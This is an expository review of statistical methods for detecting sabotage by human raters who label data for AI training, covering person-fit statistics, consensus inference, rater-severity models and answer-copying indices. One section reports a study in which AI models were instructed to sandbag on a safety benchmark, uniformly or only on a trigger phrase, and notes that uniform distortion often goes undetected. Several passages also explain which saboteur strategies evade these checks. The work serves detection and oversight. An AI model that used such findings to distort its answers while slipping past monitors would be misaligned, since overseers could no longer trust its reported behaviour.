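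The simulated guessers are the closer match to a saboteur, because they got 80% of the easiest items wrong. A rater who mislabelled 12 clear-cut tasks out of 72 would look much like them. But the simulation favoured the statistic, because all the misbehaviour was on the easiest or hardest items, where it stands out most, and because the calculation used each item's true difficulty, which an AI company would have to estimate.

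To simulate people who do worse than they could, Armstrong and colleagues picked 18, 24 or 36 of their 121 items at random and made each answer right with a probability of 0.2. At the 5% level, using estimated abilities, plain l_z caught 53%, 67% and 83% of such people when their ability was average. Many of the chosen answers would have been wrong anyway, so tampering with 18 items changed only about 10 answers.

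Able test takers were much easier to catch, because a wrong answer from someone who is nearly always right is strong evidence of tampering. For those two standard deviations above average, tampering with 18 items changed about 13 answers, and l_z caught 99% of these test takers. If this carries over to rating, a saboteur whose other work is excellent would be easier to detect than a mediocre one.

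The same simulations show what weakens the test:

- **Estimated ability.** With 18 items affected, l_z caught 84% of average people when it used their true ability, compared with 53% when it used an estimate. The tampering itself lowers the estimate, which makes the wrong answers look less surprising. Armstrong and colleagues suggest leaving out suspicious answers when estimating ability, and *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* tackles the same problem by improving the estimate in repeated steps.
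- **Weak items.** When the average discrimination of the items fell from 1 to 0.5, the share caught dropped from 53% to 20%. Preference tasks may be nearer the weak end, because honest people disagree about them so often.
- **Items of similar difficulty.** If all items are equally hard and discriminate equally well, every pattern with the same total score is equally probable, and person-fit has nothing to work with.

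When every item on a test is too hard for the person, the statistic can flag saboteurs less often than honest test takers. Armstrong and colleagues simulated people 1.5 standard deviations above average on a test made up entirely of harder items, this time using their true ability. The statistic flagged 5.2% of the honest ones. When people deliberately gave wrong answers to 18, 24 and 36 items, it flagged 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.3%. More sabotage made detection less likely because, on items that someone will probably get wrong, another wrong answer makes the pattern look more typical. A saboteur who keeps to the hardest tasks would be harder to detect for the same reason.

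### Statistics that need no item response model

All of these calculations depend on a model of how ability and difficulty produce answers, and a wrong model can lead to unfair accusations. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found in simulations that a wrong model could greatly inflate the false positive rate for people at particular ability levels, even when the overall rate looked acceptable. A company that checked only the overall rate could wrongly accuse mostly its weakest raters, or mostly its best ones, without noticing.

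Group-based statistics are an alternative that compares people directly with each other. They rank the items by how many people got them right, then check whether a person's answers fit that ranking. Tendeiro's *PerFit*, a free software package, includes both kinds of statistic.

The simplest person-fit statistic counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the person misses the easier one and gets the harder one right. Ann has none. Bea has 6, because Bea missed the easiest item, which forms an error with each of the six items Bea got right. Cal has 12 and Dan has 24, the maximum for anyone with six right out of ten.

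U3 refines this by taking into account how far apart the items are in difficulty. It gives each item the log-odds of the share of all test takers who got it right, and adds these up over the person's right answers to get a sum S. It then compares S with the highest and lowest sums possible for someone with the same number of right answers:

U3 = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min)

U3 is 0 for a perfectly orderly pattern and 1 for a completely reversed one. If the shares in the group match the ten probabilities in the example, U3 is 0 for Ann, 0.27 for Bea, 0.51 for Cal and 1 for Dan. U3 doesn't require an estimate of ability, because it compares each person's pattern only with possible patterns that have the same total score.

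H^T measures how well a person's pattern of right and wrong answers matches everyone else's. It adds up the covariances between that person's answers and each other test taker's, then divides by the highest sum possible given their scores. Linacre, in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, explains that random answers give a value near zero, while people who fit a standard item response model have somewhat positive values. Reversed answers would tend to give a negative value.

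H^T has performed well in simulations. In 2003, George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics and found H^T more powerful than several that rely on an item response model, including l_z. A cutoff of 0.22 worked best for identifying aberrant test takers, although Linacre suggests that each dataset may need its own cutoff, set by simulation. In *Adjusted Rasch Person Fit Statistics*, H^T clearly outperformed four model-based statistics on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10.

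The advantage may not extend to real exams. Sinharay (2017), in *How to Compare Parametric and Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics Using Real Data*, found no clear winner between H^T and l_z*. Researchers choose how simulated cheaters behave, so which statistic does best in simulations may partly depend on those choices. The group-based statistics are also simplest to use when everyone has answered the same items, which raters often have not. If many people in the group misbehave, they distort the ranking that the statistics use as their standard.

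### A real exam with known suspects

Gorney and colleagues also applied their statistics to a real licensing exam with 170 items and 1,644 candidates. The testing programme had already investigated the exam and concluded that 61 items had leaked and that 48 candidates had probably cheated. At the 1% level, l_z* flagged 13 of the 48 (27%), but it also flagged 12% of the other 1,596 candidates, or about 190 people. The skewness correction flagged slightly fewer of those other candidates and the same 13 of the 48, while plain l_z flagged 8 of the 48.

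These results are much worse than the simulations would suggest. On the longest simulated test, the corrected statistic caught 78% of people who had seen a third of the items. The real exam was more than twice as long, and more than a third of its items had leaked. One likely reason for the gap is that the simulated cheats knew all of the hardest items, while the real cheats may have seen only some of the leaked items, which were not necessarily the hardest. Someone who knows a random selection of the answers produces a pattern of right and wrong answers much like that of a more able person.

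The 12% is harder to interpret. Gorney and colleagues take it as a sign that some of the other candidates also behaved unusually, perhaps including cheats whom the programme missed. They may be right, but the programme used the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally well and that nobody gets an item right by guessing. If those assumptions were wrong, many honest candidates could have been flagged. Either way, a nominal false positive rate of 1% doesn't guarantee that a test will flag only about 1% of the people nobody suspects.

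### What misfit cannot explain

An improbable pattern can have many causes. Conijn's *Person-misfit in item response models* calls the traditional measures primitive because they flag unexpected performance without explaining it. It names test anxiety as a possible cause alongside cheating. If the exam began with its easiest questions, Dan may have been too nervous to think during the first few minutes, or may have misread the instructions. The statistic ignores the order of the questions, so it would be −5.96 in any of these cases.

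A rater could also have a very low l_z without wanting to damage the model. Raters who reject the consensus on what counts as harmful will get many "easy" safety labels wrong, and so will raters who have misunderstood one of the rules.

More specific tests can narrow down the explanations. Sinharay, like Gorney and colleagues, points out that person-fit statistics detect any kind of misfit, and that someone with a particular suspicion may do better with a method built for it. For example, an examiner who knows which questions leaked can compare a candidate's performance on those questions with performance on the rest. An AI company could do the same with a topic that a saboteur might target, but it would first have to guess the topic.

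Person-fit statistics cannot separate some explanations for a pattern of answers. Suppose a careless rater picks one of two responses at random, while a saboteur judges every pair honestly but then reverses a random half of the labels. If the saboteur's honest judgment is right with probability P, the label is right with probability ½P + ½(1 − P), which is one half whatever P is. Both raters are right half the time on every task, easy or hard, so no statistic that uses only their right and wrong answers can tell them apart. For exams, Sinharay advises combining person-fit statistics with other evidence, such as seating charts, video recordings and interviews. Seating charts don't exist for most raters, but a company can compare their labels with those of other raters and check how long each label took.

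## Scoring raters when there is no answer key

Calculating person-fit statistics requires knowing which of a person's answers were right. An AI company has that information for check questions and for safety labels that follow directly from a written rule, but for most preference labels it has only the raters' choices. It can still score raters by inferring a consensus label for each item and then measuring how each rater departs from those labels. The second step works much as it does for exams, but the first creates a new problem because the raters under suspicion help determine the labels they are scored against.

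### Inferring the key

The simplest consensus label is the majority vote, which gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that also estimates how reliable each rater is:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to make new guesses, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
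4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guesses stop changing.

If a rater is equally accurate on both options, their vote is weighted by the log-odds that they are right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the first picks A and two of the second kind pick B, the majority vote is B, but the weighted vote gives A a probability of 0.80 of being correct. A rater who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. Once the method has recognised that such a rater reverses every label, their labels are as useful as those of an honest rater who is right 80% of the time.

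The method keeps a separate error rate for each true label, so a rater who often passes harmful responses as safe, but rarely makes the opposite mistake, will stand out. But it assumes that a rater is as likely to err on an easy item as on a hard one, so it can't supply the success probabilities that person-fit statistics need.

Wullschleger and colleagues replace the error rates with an item response model to get those probabilities. They also start from the majority vote and alternate between two steps. The trait step holds the labels fixed and adjusts the raters' abilities and the items' difficulties to make the observed choices more probable. The label step holds the abilities and difficulties fixed and recalculates the probability of each possible true label. The inferred labels remain probabilities throughout, so the method never treats a near tie as settled. They ran 10,000 rounds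 on each dataset.

The method recovered raters' abilities reliably on five of the six datasets. It recovered item difficulty less precisely, and item discrimination less precisely still. This is a problem for l_z, whose weights depend on all three. A company that infers its own answer key can therefore be more confident that a rater is often wrong than that the rater's errors form a strange pattern.

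A rater's own labels also distort the key. Suppose three raters label every item. Two are honest and right 80% of the time. The third is a saboteur who is just as able but reverses every judgment, and so is right 20% of the time. Measured against the majority vote, the saboteur appears to be right 48% of the time, because some majorities include the saboteur's vote. Leaving a rater's labels out of the key when scoring that rater removes this distortion. On items where the two honest raters agree, the saboteur would match them only 24% of the time, compared with 76% for a third honest rater.

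Some bad work is hard to detect from error rates. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* warns that methods like Dawid and Skene's may not fully account for deliberately low effort or patterned answers. It therefore also models the order of a worker's answers with a Markov chain, in which the probability of each answer depends on the one before. This could expose a worker who alternates between the two options.

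### Mostly honest or mostly reversed

None of these methods can determine from the labels alone whether most raters are honest or most are reversing their labels. For an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a rater of ability 1 picks A with probability 0.73 if the true label is A. If the true label is instead B and the rater's ability is −1, the rater is right with probability 0.27 and so still picks A with probability 0.73.

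The same change can be made across the whole dataset. If we reverse every true label and switch the sign of every ability and difficulty, every observed choice is exactly as probable as before, so we can't determine which set of labels is correct by collecting more data of the same kind. Wullschleger and colleagues call this property a label-flip symmetry. It holds for the one- and two-parameter models, and Dawid and Skene's method has an equivalent one.

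Starting from the majority vote chooses between a solution and its reverse by assuming that the majority is usually right. Wullschleger and colleagues argue that the method would probably settle on the reversed solution only if more than half of the labels were wrong, and that such data would be uninformative anyway. Their second claim seems too pessimistic. If most raters were reversing their labels, a company that knew this could flip the labels and use them. It would need only a few items with known answers to detect the reversal.

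*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that when an AI model grades other models' work, measuring any property of the grader itself, such as how often it is right, requires known answers or several wordings of the same instruction. Measures of internal consistency are no substitute, because errors that cluster together can raise them.

Wullschleger and colleagues came closest to testing saboteurs in an experiment with Dopanim, a set of about 10,000 photographs of lookalike animals. Twenty people had labelled the photographs, and each photograph had about five labels. The researchers replaced all the labels of up to half of these people with random ones, then checked how well each method recovered the true labels. Every method coped with a few corrupted raters, and the advantage over a plain majority vote grew as more raters were corrupted. The item response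 models did worse than Dawid and Skene's method when few raters were corrupted and better when many were.

Sabotage of preference labels would be harder to withstand. Dopanim has 15 kinds of animal, so two people labelling at random agree only about 7% of the time and their errors scatter. When a preference comparison has two options, all the wrong labels for an item go to the same option. Two saboteurs who reverse judgments that would have been right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, as often as two honest raters of the same ability. If half of the raters did this, neither side would have a majority on average. The experiment also measured only whether the methods recovered the labels, not whether they identified the corrupted raters.

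### Harsh raters and cautious ones

Some rating jobs ask for a score on a scale instead of a choice. The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use for marked essays, separates the quality of the work from the habits of the person scoring it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version of it:

log( P_k / P_(k−1) ) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

P_k is the probability that rater j gives output n the score k on criterion i, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below. θ_n is the output's quality, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ_j is the rater's severity. The threshold τ_jk is how much quality this rater requires to give a score of k rather than k − 1.

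Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold is 0.5. A rater of severity 0 who is deciding between the two scores gives the higher one 62% of the time, while a rater of severity 1 does so 38% of the time. Raters also differ in centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Raters with this habit have thresholds that are far apart, so an output has to be very good or very bad to get an extreme score from them. The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds therefore measures centrality.

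The 15 raters in the OpenAI dataset scored summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, giving 6,312 ratings in all. Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be harsh, and raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10 also stood out for centrality, with widely spaced thresholds for many of the 19 sources of summaries.

These habits changed the rankings. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI models. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for the raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Harsh raters, including rater 10, had scored one of those two models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. The overlap between raters was limited, with only 371 summaries scored by at least two people, and agreement on those was poor to moderate.

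Severity and centrality don't measure sabotage. A saboteur who reversed the scale, giving 1 instead of 7 and 2 instead of 6, would seem neither harsh nor lenient if good and bad outputs were equally common. In the OpenAI data, where most raters seldom gave low scores, the same saboteur would look extremely harsh. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for feedback and retraining. This is a sensible way to choose whom to retrain, but it flags the same share of raters whether or not any did something wrong.

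### When a rater picks the worse of two

Severity largely cancels out of a preference label, because a harsh rater marks down both responses. Preference labelling is closer to comparative judgement, a method of marking schoolwork in which teachers look at two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model then turns their choices into scores. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, note that this model is practically identical to the Rasch model, the simplest item response model. Methods for finding odd test takers can therefore be applied to judges with little change.

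In their example, student A's work has a score of 1.65 and student B's −0.72, so the model gives a 91% chance that a judge will prefer A. The residual is the gap between that probability and the judge's actual choice. It is 0.09 for a judge who picks A and 0.91 for one who picks B. Infit, the usual misfit statistic, is the sum of a judge's squared residuals divided by the total expected from a typical judge, so typical judges score about 1. The table shows how the average infit of three kinds of judge varies with how clear the comparisons are.

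| Chance that a typical judge picks the better work | Typical judge | Judge who picks at random | Judge who reverses every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 91% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |

A saboteur is easy to tell from a careful or careless judge on clear comparisons, but infit can't distinguish the three on close calls.

No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, uses infit routinely. According to its *Judge Infit*, the value is a reliable guide only once a judge has made at least 20 decisions. Above that number, judges of primary school work average 1.04, and a value of 1.74 or more suggests inconsistency with the others. In its national assessments, the company excludes judges from moderation if their infit is more than two standard deviations above that of the other judges on the task. It warns that a high value doesn't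 mean the judge is wrong, since the judge may have rushed or have a different view of good writing. Jones and Davies describe a useful follow-up, which is to remove the judge's decisions, recalculate all the scores and see whether they change much.

The method needs good scores for the work, which come from repeated comparisons. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough, but a response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison.

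A company could get around this by taking the probabilities from a reward model, which can score responses outside its training data. It would have to train the reward model without the suspect's labels, so that the suspect couldn't influence the standard. But any bias in the reward model would count against honest raters. If the model overrated long answers, for example, raters who rightly preferred short ones would look like misfits.

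Another approach is to estimate the judges' reliability and the models' scores together. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a discrimination γ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of preferring model i to model j is σ(γ(s_i − s_j)), where s_i and s_j are the models' scores. If the scores differ by 1.5, a judge with a γ of 1 prefers the better model 82% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.5 prefers it 68% of the time. A judge with a γ of 0 would choose at random, and one with a negative γ would usually prefer the worse model. The label-flip problem remains, because changing the sign of every γ and every score leaves all the probabilities the same.

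### Suspicious voters on AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards already screen for odd voters. On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. By January 2024, the site had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users. Because users wrote their own prompts, they judged almost no items in common, so Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same two models.

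Their test gives each vote a p-value, which is the share of earlier votes that favoured the second model at least as strongly as this vote does. If the second model usually gets 10% of the votes, a vote for it has a p-value of about 0.1. Fisher's method then combines a user's votes by adding up −2 ln p, so this vote adds about 4.6. The test compares the total with a cutoff five times, at randomly chosen points in the user's first 100 votes, which makes it harder for the user to time their behaviour around the checks.

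Chiang and colleagues evaluated the test on 25 normal users and 25 anomalous ones, whom they had picked by hand for entering repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. None of the anomalous users was known to be a saboteur. At the stricter of the two significance levels they tried, 10%, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the normal ones, so its power was 52%. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but that is roughly the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The anomalous users it missed had behaved oddly only some of the time.

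The test may be less sensitive to reversed votes than it could be. A vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1, even when that model is unpopular, so only half of the surprising votes add much to the total. Suppose the better model gets 90% of the votes in every pair, is listed second half of the time, and nobody votes for a tie. After 100 votes, the expected total is about 33 for an ordinary voter and 208 for one who reverses every choice. Both are below the cutoff of about 243, so the test would usually flag neither voter. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same formula.

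Simulation gives a better cutoff because it doesn't rely on a theoretical curve that may not apply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes calculating how probable a user's votes are under ordinary voting, then simulating many ordinary voters to see how often chance produces a result as extreme. This method is very close to person-fit. It requires a record of voting known to be honest.

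*3D Arena* (2025), a leaderboard for AI-generated 3D models, uses a simpler test of how often each user agrees with the community consensus. It flags users only if chance would produce their result less than once in 100,000 times, and it flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. At that threshold, if honest users agree with the consensus 70% of the time, even someone who always disagreed would have to vote ten times before the test could flag them. The test could also flag an honest user with unusual taste.

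### An experiment on AI models told to distort their answers

The closest experiment to catching a saboteur with l_z used AI models as the test takers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect sandbagging, deliberately distorting one's performance on a test. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to a large group of AI models' responses to 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark that counts refusing as the right answer.

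They then told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. In uniform runs, the instruction applied to every request. In targeted runs, it applied only to the category of harm in which the model was normally weakest, and in triggered runs, it applied only when a certain phrase appeared. They worded the instruction as a plain order, a persona to adopt, or an incentive.

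Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated l_z for 171 models behaving normally and set the cutoff at the value that flagged 10% of them. This cutoff was −0.87, whereas the normal curve would have put it at −1.28, which is another sign that the curve is a poor guide. The table shows how many runs the statistic flagged.

| Requests affected | Plain order | Persona | Incentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
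| Weakest category (targeted) | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Requests with the phrase (triggered) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| All requests (uniform) | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Selective caution was easy to see because the models refused requests they would normally have answered, while behaving as usual elsewhere. Uniform caution mostly made a model look like a different, more cautious model, with a pattern that was normal for that level of caution. Shortening the test to 100 requests hardly changed the results for the plain order.

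A second check, which compared a new estimate of each model's ability from 40 items with its past ability, flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. Together, the two checks detected 94–97% of runs of each kind. Because a model is flagged if it fails either check, the combined false positive rate is at least the 10% that l_z has alone.

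These results are encouraging, but they only partly apply to human raters. The models were following an instruction to distort their answers and did not try to avoid detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to catch than ones that vary their responses more cleverly. The study also had only about 30 runs of each kind, so the 90% for targeted runs is compatible with a true rate of roughly 75% to 97%.

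The distortion was also in the opposite direction from that of a saboteur, who gives wrong labels on purpose. Extra caution produces more right answers on this benchmark, so the models resembled exam cheats who had seen some of the questions. A saboteur's wrong answers on easy items should lower l_z as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

The biggest difference is that a company would have to infer the right answers and the difficulty of each item from raters who have mostly seen different items. The models all answered the same 196 items, the benchmark supplied the right answers, and the difficulties came from a large group that was behaving normally. The check against past ability also needs a record of honest work, which a rater who took the job in order to sabotage it wouldn't have.

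### Raters who share few items

If 1,000 raters each label 300 items, and three raters are assigned at random to every item, the project covers 100,000 items. Each rater's labels can be compared with 600 labels from other raters, which is enough to see whether that rater disagrees with the others unusually often. But any two raters share only 0.6 items on average, so there is almost no data for comparing a particular pair.

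Three labels also give little information about how hard an item is, because the vote can only be unanimous or two to one. If each rater has a 90% chance of labelling an item correctly, the vote still splits 27% of the time. If the chance is only 60%, it splits 72% of the time. A split vote therefore suggests that an item is hard but doesn't establish it, and a statistic that relies on knowing which items are easy loses much of its power. Wullschleger and colleagues failed to recover raters' abilities reliably on only one dataset, which had the fewest labels per item, at three. They also had trouble recovering item difficulty on a dataset with 51 labels per item, so sparse labels may not be the whole explanation.

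More labels don't help if they come from groups of raters who share no items. Suppose two contracting firms supply raters, and each firm's raters see different items. If one firm's scores are lower, its raters may be harsher or its items worse, and no model can separate the two explanations. The label-flip symmetry also applies to each group separately, so one firm's raters could be reversing their labels while the other's were honest, and nobody could detect it from the labels alone. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, but stress that extra ratings are not enough unless the raters' assignments also overlap.

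A company can create that overlap by mixing a common set of items into everyone's work. A set of 72 items, as in the longest test Gorney and colleagues simulated, would take up 24% of each rater's 300 labels in the example. Each of these items would get 1,000 labels, so the company would know their difficulty very precisely. But this would leave less of the labelling budget for other items, and a saboteur whose chosen topic doesn't appear in the common set could label all of it honestly.

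## Answer-copying indices: do two test takers agree too often?

An answer-copying index tests whether two people share more identical answers than chance explains. It can detect people who copy from each other or settle their answers in advance, even when each person's pattern of right and wrong answers looks ordinary. Counting identical answers doesn't require an answer key, which is an advantage for preference labels. But honest people agree too, so the examiner has to work out how much agreement to expect from two people who never cooperated.

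### Counting matches

Suppose a particular candidate, working honestly on a question with four options, picks the right answer A with probability 0.70 and the wrong answers B, C and D with probabilities 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The candidate has a 70% chance of honestly matching a neighbour who picked A, but a 3% chance of matching one who picked D.

If a candidate copies an answer, a match is certain. A match on A is therefore only 1.4 times as probable with copying as without it, while a match on D is 33 times as probable. On questions like this, ten shared right answers are as strong evidence of copying as one shared D. This is why examiners pay so much attention to shared wrong answers, although a popular wrong answer such as B is much weaker evidence than a rare one.

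For a whole test, let M be the number of identical answers and π_i the chance of a match on item i if nobody copied. Each item is then like the flip of a biased coin, with a different bias for each item, and M is the number of heads. An examiner can work out the exact distribution of M by adding one item at a time. With match probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, all three items match 7% of the time and exactly two match 38% of the time. On a long test, a normal curve is a good approximation, and the examiner can calculate

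z = (M − Σ π_i) / √( Σ π_i (1 − π_i) )

which is the number of standard deviations by which the matches exceed their expected number.

In a hypothetical 50-question test, the suspected source got 35 questions right and 15 wrong. Without copying, the suspected copier would have a 60% chance of giving each of the source's right answers and a 15% chance of picking each of the source's wrong options. The expected number of matches is 35 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.15 = 23.25, with a standard deviation of 3.21. If the two share 36 answers, z is 3.97, and the normal curve gives a probability of about 1 in 28,000 for a z at least that high. An examiner who accepts a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag pairs with a z of at least 3.09, which here means 34 or more matches.

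The table shows how often the copier would reach 34 matches after copying a random selection of the source's answers.

| Share of answers copied | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1% | 5% | 21% | 57% | 90% | Over 99% |

Light copying is almost undetectable, partly because many of the copied answers would have matched anyway. Copying 20 answers changes only about 11 of them. Detection also depends heavily on the source's mistakes. If the source had answered every question correctly, the expected number of matches would be 30 and the cutoff 41, and the power to detect someone who copied 40% of the answers would drop from 57% to 18%.

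### Is counting the best test?

Examiners used match counts for decades without proof that no better test existed. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2018) supplied a partial proof using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about choosing between two precise explanations. Here, the explanations are that nobody copied and that the suspect copied one particular set of items. For each possible result, we divide its probability if the suspect copied by its probability if nobody did. Of all tests with the same false positive rate, the most powerful one flags the results with the highest ratios.

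An examiner doesn't know which items the suspect copied, and the likelihood ratio depends on which ones they were. But Romero and colleagues proved that the ratio rises with the number of matches for every possible set of copied items. For example, if ten items each have a 50% chance of matching without copying, and the suspect copied three of them, the ratio is 0.67 at five matches, 2.3 at seven and 8 at ten. Flagging every pair above a certain number of matches is therefore the most powerful test, whichever items the suspect copied.

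The proof covers only tests based on the number of matches. It therefore doesn't rule out a better test that also uses which answers matched, for example by giving extra weight to rare mistakes.

The proof also assumes the examiner knows how likely each person is to choose each option, which is a more serious problem in practice. Real examiners have to estimate these chances, and small errors add up over a whole test. In the 50-question example, suppose the examiner puts the suspect's chance of giving each of the source's right answers at 60%, but the true chance is 70%. An honest suspect would then reach 34 matches about 13 times in 1,000, instead of less than once in 1,000.

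The same researchers, Jara, Riascos and Romero, ran into this problem on real exams with a different index. *Detección de copia en pruebas del estado* tested an index that Leonardo Sotaridona, Wim van der Linden and Rob Meijer had published in 2006. The index assumes that a pair's chance of choosing the same option doesn't vary from question to question, and the researchers relabelled the options to make this more realistic. They applied it to pairs of students who had sat in different rooms, with a nominal rate of 1 false positive per 1,000 pairs. The index flagged more than that on 35 of the 36 test forms, and 19.6 per 1,000 on the worst. The researchers blame the assumption, but they also mention that the two worst forms had the weakest security, so some of those students may really have shared leaked answers.

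### Omega, the generalized binomial test, gamma and the K-index

The best-known indices differ mainly in where they get the probabilities. James Wollack's omega index, from 1997, uses a nominal response model, which covers every option instead of only right and wrong. The probability that someone of ability θ picks option v on item i is

P_iv = e^(ξ_iv + λ_iv θ) / Σ_h e^(ξ_ih + λ_ih θ)

The sum runs over all the item's options. ξ is an option's general popularity, and λ is how that popularity changes with ability. Suppose a question has a right answer A (ξ = 1, λ = 1) and two wrong ones, B (0.5, 0) and C (0, −0.5). Someone of ability 1 picks C only 6% of the time, while someone of ability −1 picks it 38% of the time. A shared C is therefore much stronger evidence of copying for an able candidate than for a weak one. Omega adds up the match probabilities and compares the actual number of matches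 with a normal curve, as in the formula for z.

Omega estimates the suspect's ability from answers that may include copied ones. Copying from a good student raises the estimate, which raises the expected number of matches and makes the copying look less suspicious. In *new paper on detecting cheating in testing out*, Maeda and a co-author (2016) describe a modified omega that deletes the answers the suspect probably copied. They report that it has more power than the original and controls false positives at least as well.

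Van der Linden and Sotaridona's 2006 generalized binomial test also takes its probabilities from a response model, but it calculates the exact distribution of the number of matches instead of using the normal approximation.

George Wesolowsky's gamma index, from 2000, needs no item response model. If a share r_i of all students got item i right, gamma gives student j a probability of

p_i = (1 − (1 − r_i)^a_j)^(1/a_j)

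Gamma sets each student's a_j so that their average probability of a right answer across items equals their actual share of right answers. On an item that 70% of students got right, the probability is 0.70 for a student whose a_j is 1, 0.95 if it is 2, and 0.20 if it is 0.5. For wrong answers, gamma uses the share of students who picked each option among those who got the item wrong. Unlike omega, it therefore assumes that able and weak students who get an item wrong pick each wrong option at the same rates.

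The K-index, which the American testing organisation ETS has used, is based only on wrong answers, so it ignores the evidence in shared right answers. In its basic form, it counts how many of the source's wrong answers the suspect also gave and compares this count with a binomial distribution, which assumes that each of those answers had the same chance of matching. It estimates that chance from other candidates with about as many errors as the suspect. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, point out that the ETS procedure has no power if the source made no mistakes. They found that its power to detect even substantial copying was quite low when the source had made many mistakes.

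Critics have made similar objections to error similarity analysis, another method based on shared mistakes. Thompson, in *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, quotes a review that faulted the method for ignoring shared right answers, the candidates' overall performance and the attractiveness of the wrong options they shared.

Two free software packages, Zopluoglu's *CopyDetect* and Gorney and Deng's *Detect Aberrant Behavior in Test Data* (2025), calculate many of these indices. The newer package also includes a weighted version of omega and versions that use response times.

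### One source or two partners

Many indices come in two versions. A conditional index takes one person's answers as fixed and measures how surprising it is that the other person matched them. It suits ordinary copying, where the source may not know about it. A symmetric index treats both people's answers as uncertain, so it gives the same result whichever person might be the source.

The symmetric and conditional versions use different match probabilities. Suppose two candidates both have the probabilities from the first example (0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03). The symmetric chance of a match is the sum of their squares, 0.54, whatever either candidate picked. The conditional chance is 0.70 if the source picked A and 0.03 if the source picked D. Under a conditional index, the expected number of matches is therefore lower when the source made unusual mistakes, so matches on those mistakes are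 stronger evidence of copying.

A conditional index may indicate that one student probably copied from the other, but give too little evidence of copying when the roles are reversed. This difference doesn't prove who copied, because both results depend on each student's estimated ability. Romero and colleagues consider conditional indices undesirable when students worked out their answers together, and the same reasoning would apply to raters who agree on their labels beforehand.

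### Testing the indices on pairs who could not have copied

Romero and colleagues compared omega and gamma on 12 national exams given in Colombia in 2009. Fifth- and ninth-grade students answered 36 to 54 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, language or science. The smallest exam had about 45,000 students and the largest about 406,000.

For each exam, the researchers picked 100,000 pairs of students who had sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. Any flagged pair was presumably a false positive. The researchers set the nominal false-positive rate at 1 per 1,000 and tried each index in conditional and symmetric versions, with cutoffs from the exact distribution and from the normal curve. The table shows the lowest and highest false-positive rates across the 12 exams.

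| Index | False positives per 1,000 pairs, normal curve | False positives per 1,000 pairs, exact distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, conditional | 0.52–1.07 | 1.28–1.61 |
| Omega, symmetric | 0.23–0.99 | 0.42–1.22 |
| Gamma, conditional | 0.76–1.53 | 1.70–2.59 |
| Gamma, symmetric | 0.41–1.69 | 0.66–2.15 |

Conditional omega with the normal curve stayed very close to the nominal rate. Its highest result, 1.07, means it flagged 107 pairs out of 100,000 instead of 100, a difference that chance could easily explain. The exact conditional gamma flagged at least 170 pairs on every exam.

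The exact distribution was calculated from estimated probabilities, so it was only as accurate as those estimates. The normal approximation did better because it flagged fewer pairs, which happened to offset some of the error.

To measure power, the researchers replaced a random selection of one student's answers with the other's in each of the same innocent pairs. They dropped the three versions that consistently flagged too many innocent pairs. Conditional omega with the normal curve had the highest power of the remaining versions they compared, on every exam and whatever share of the answers they replaced.

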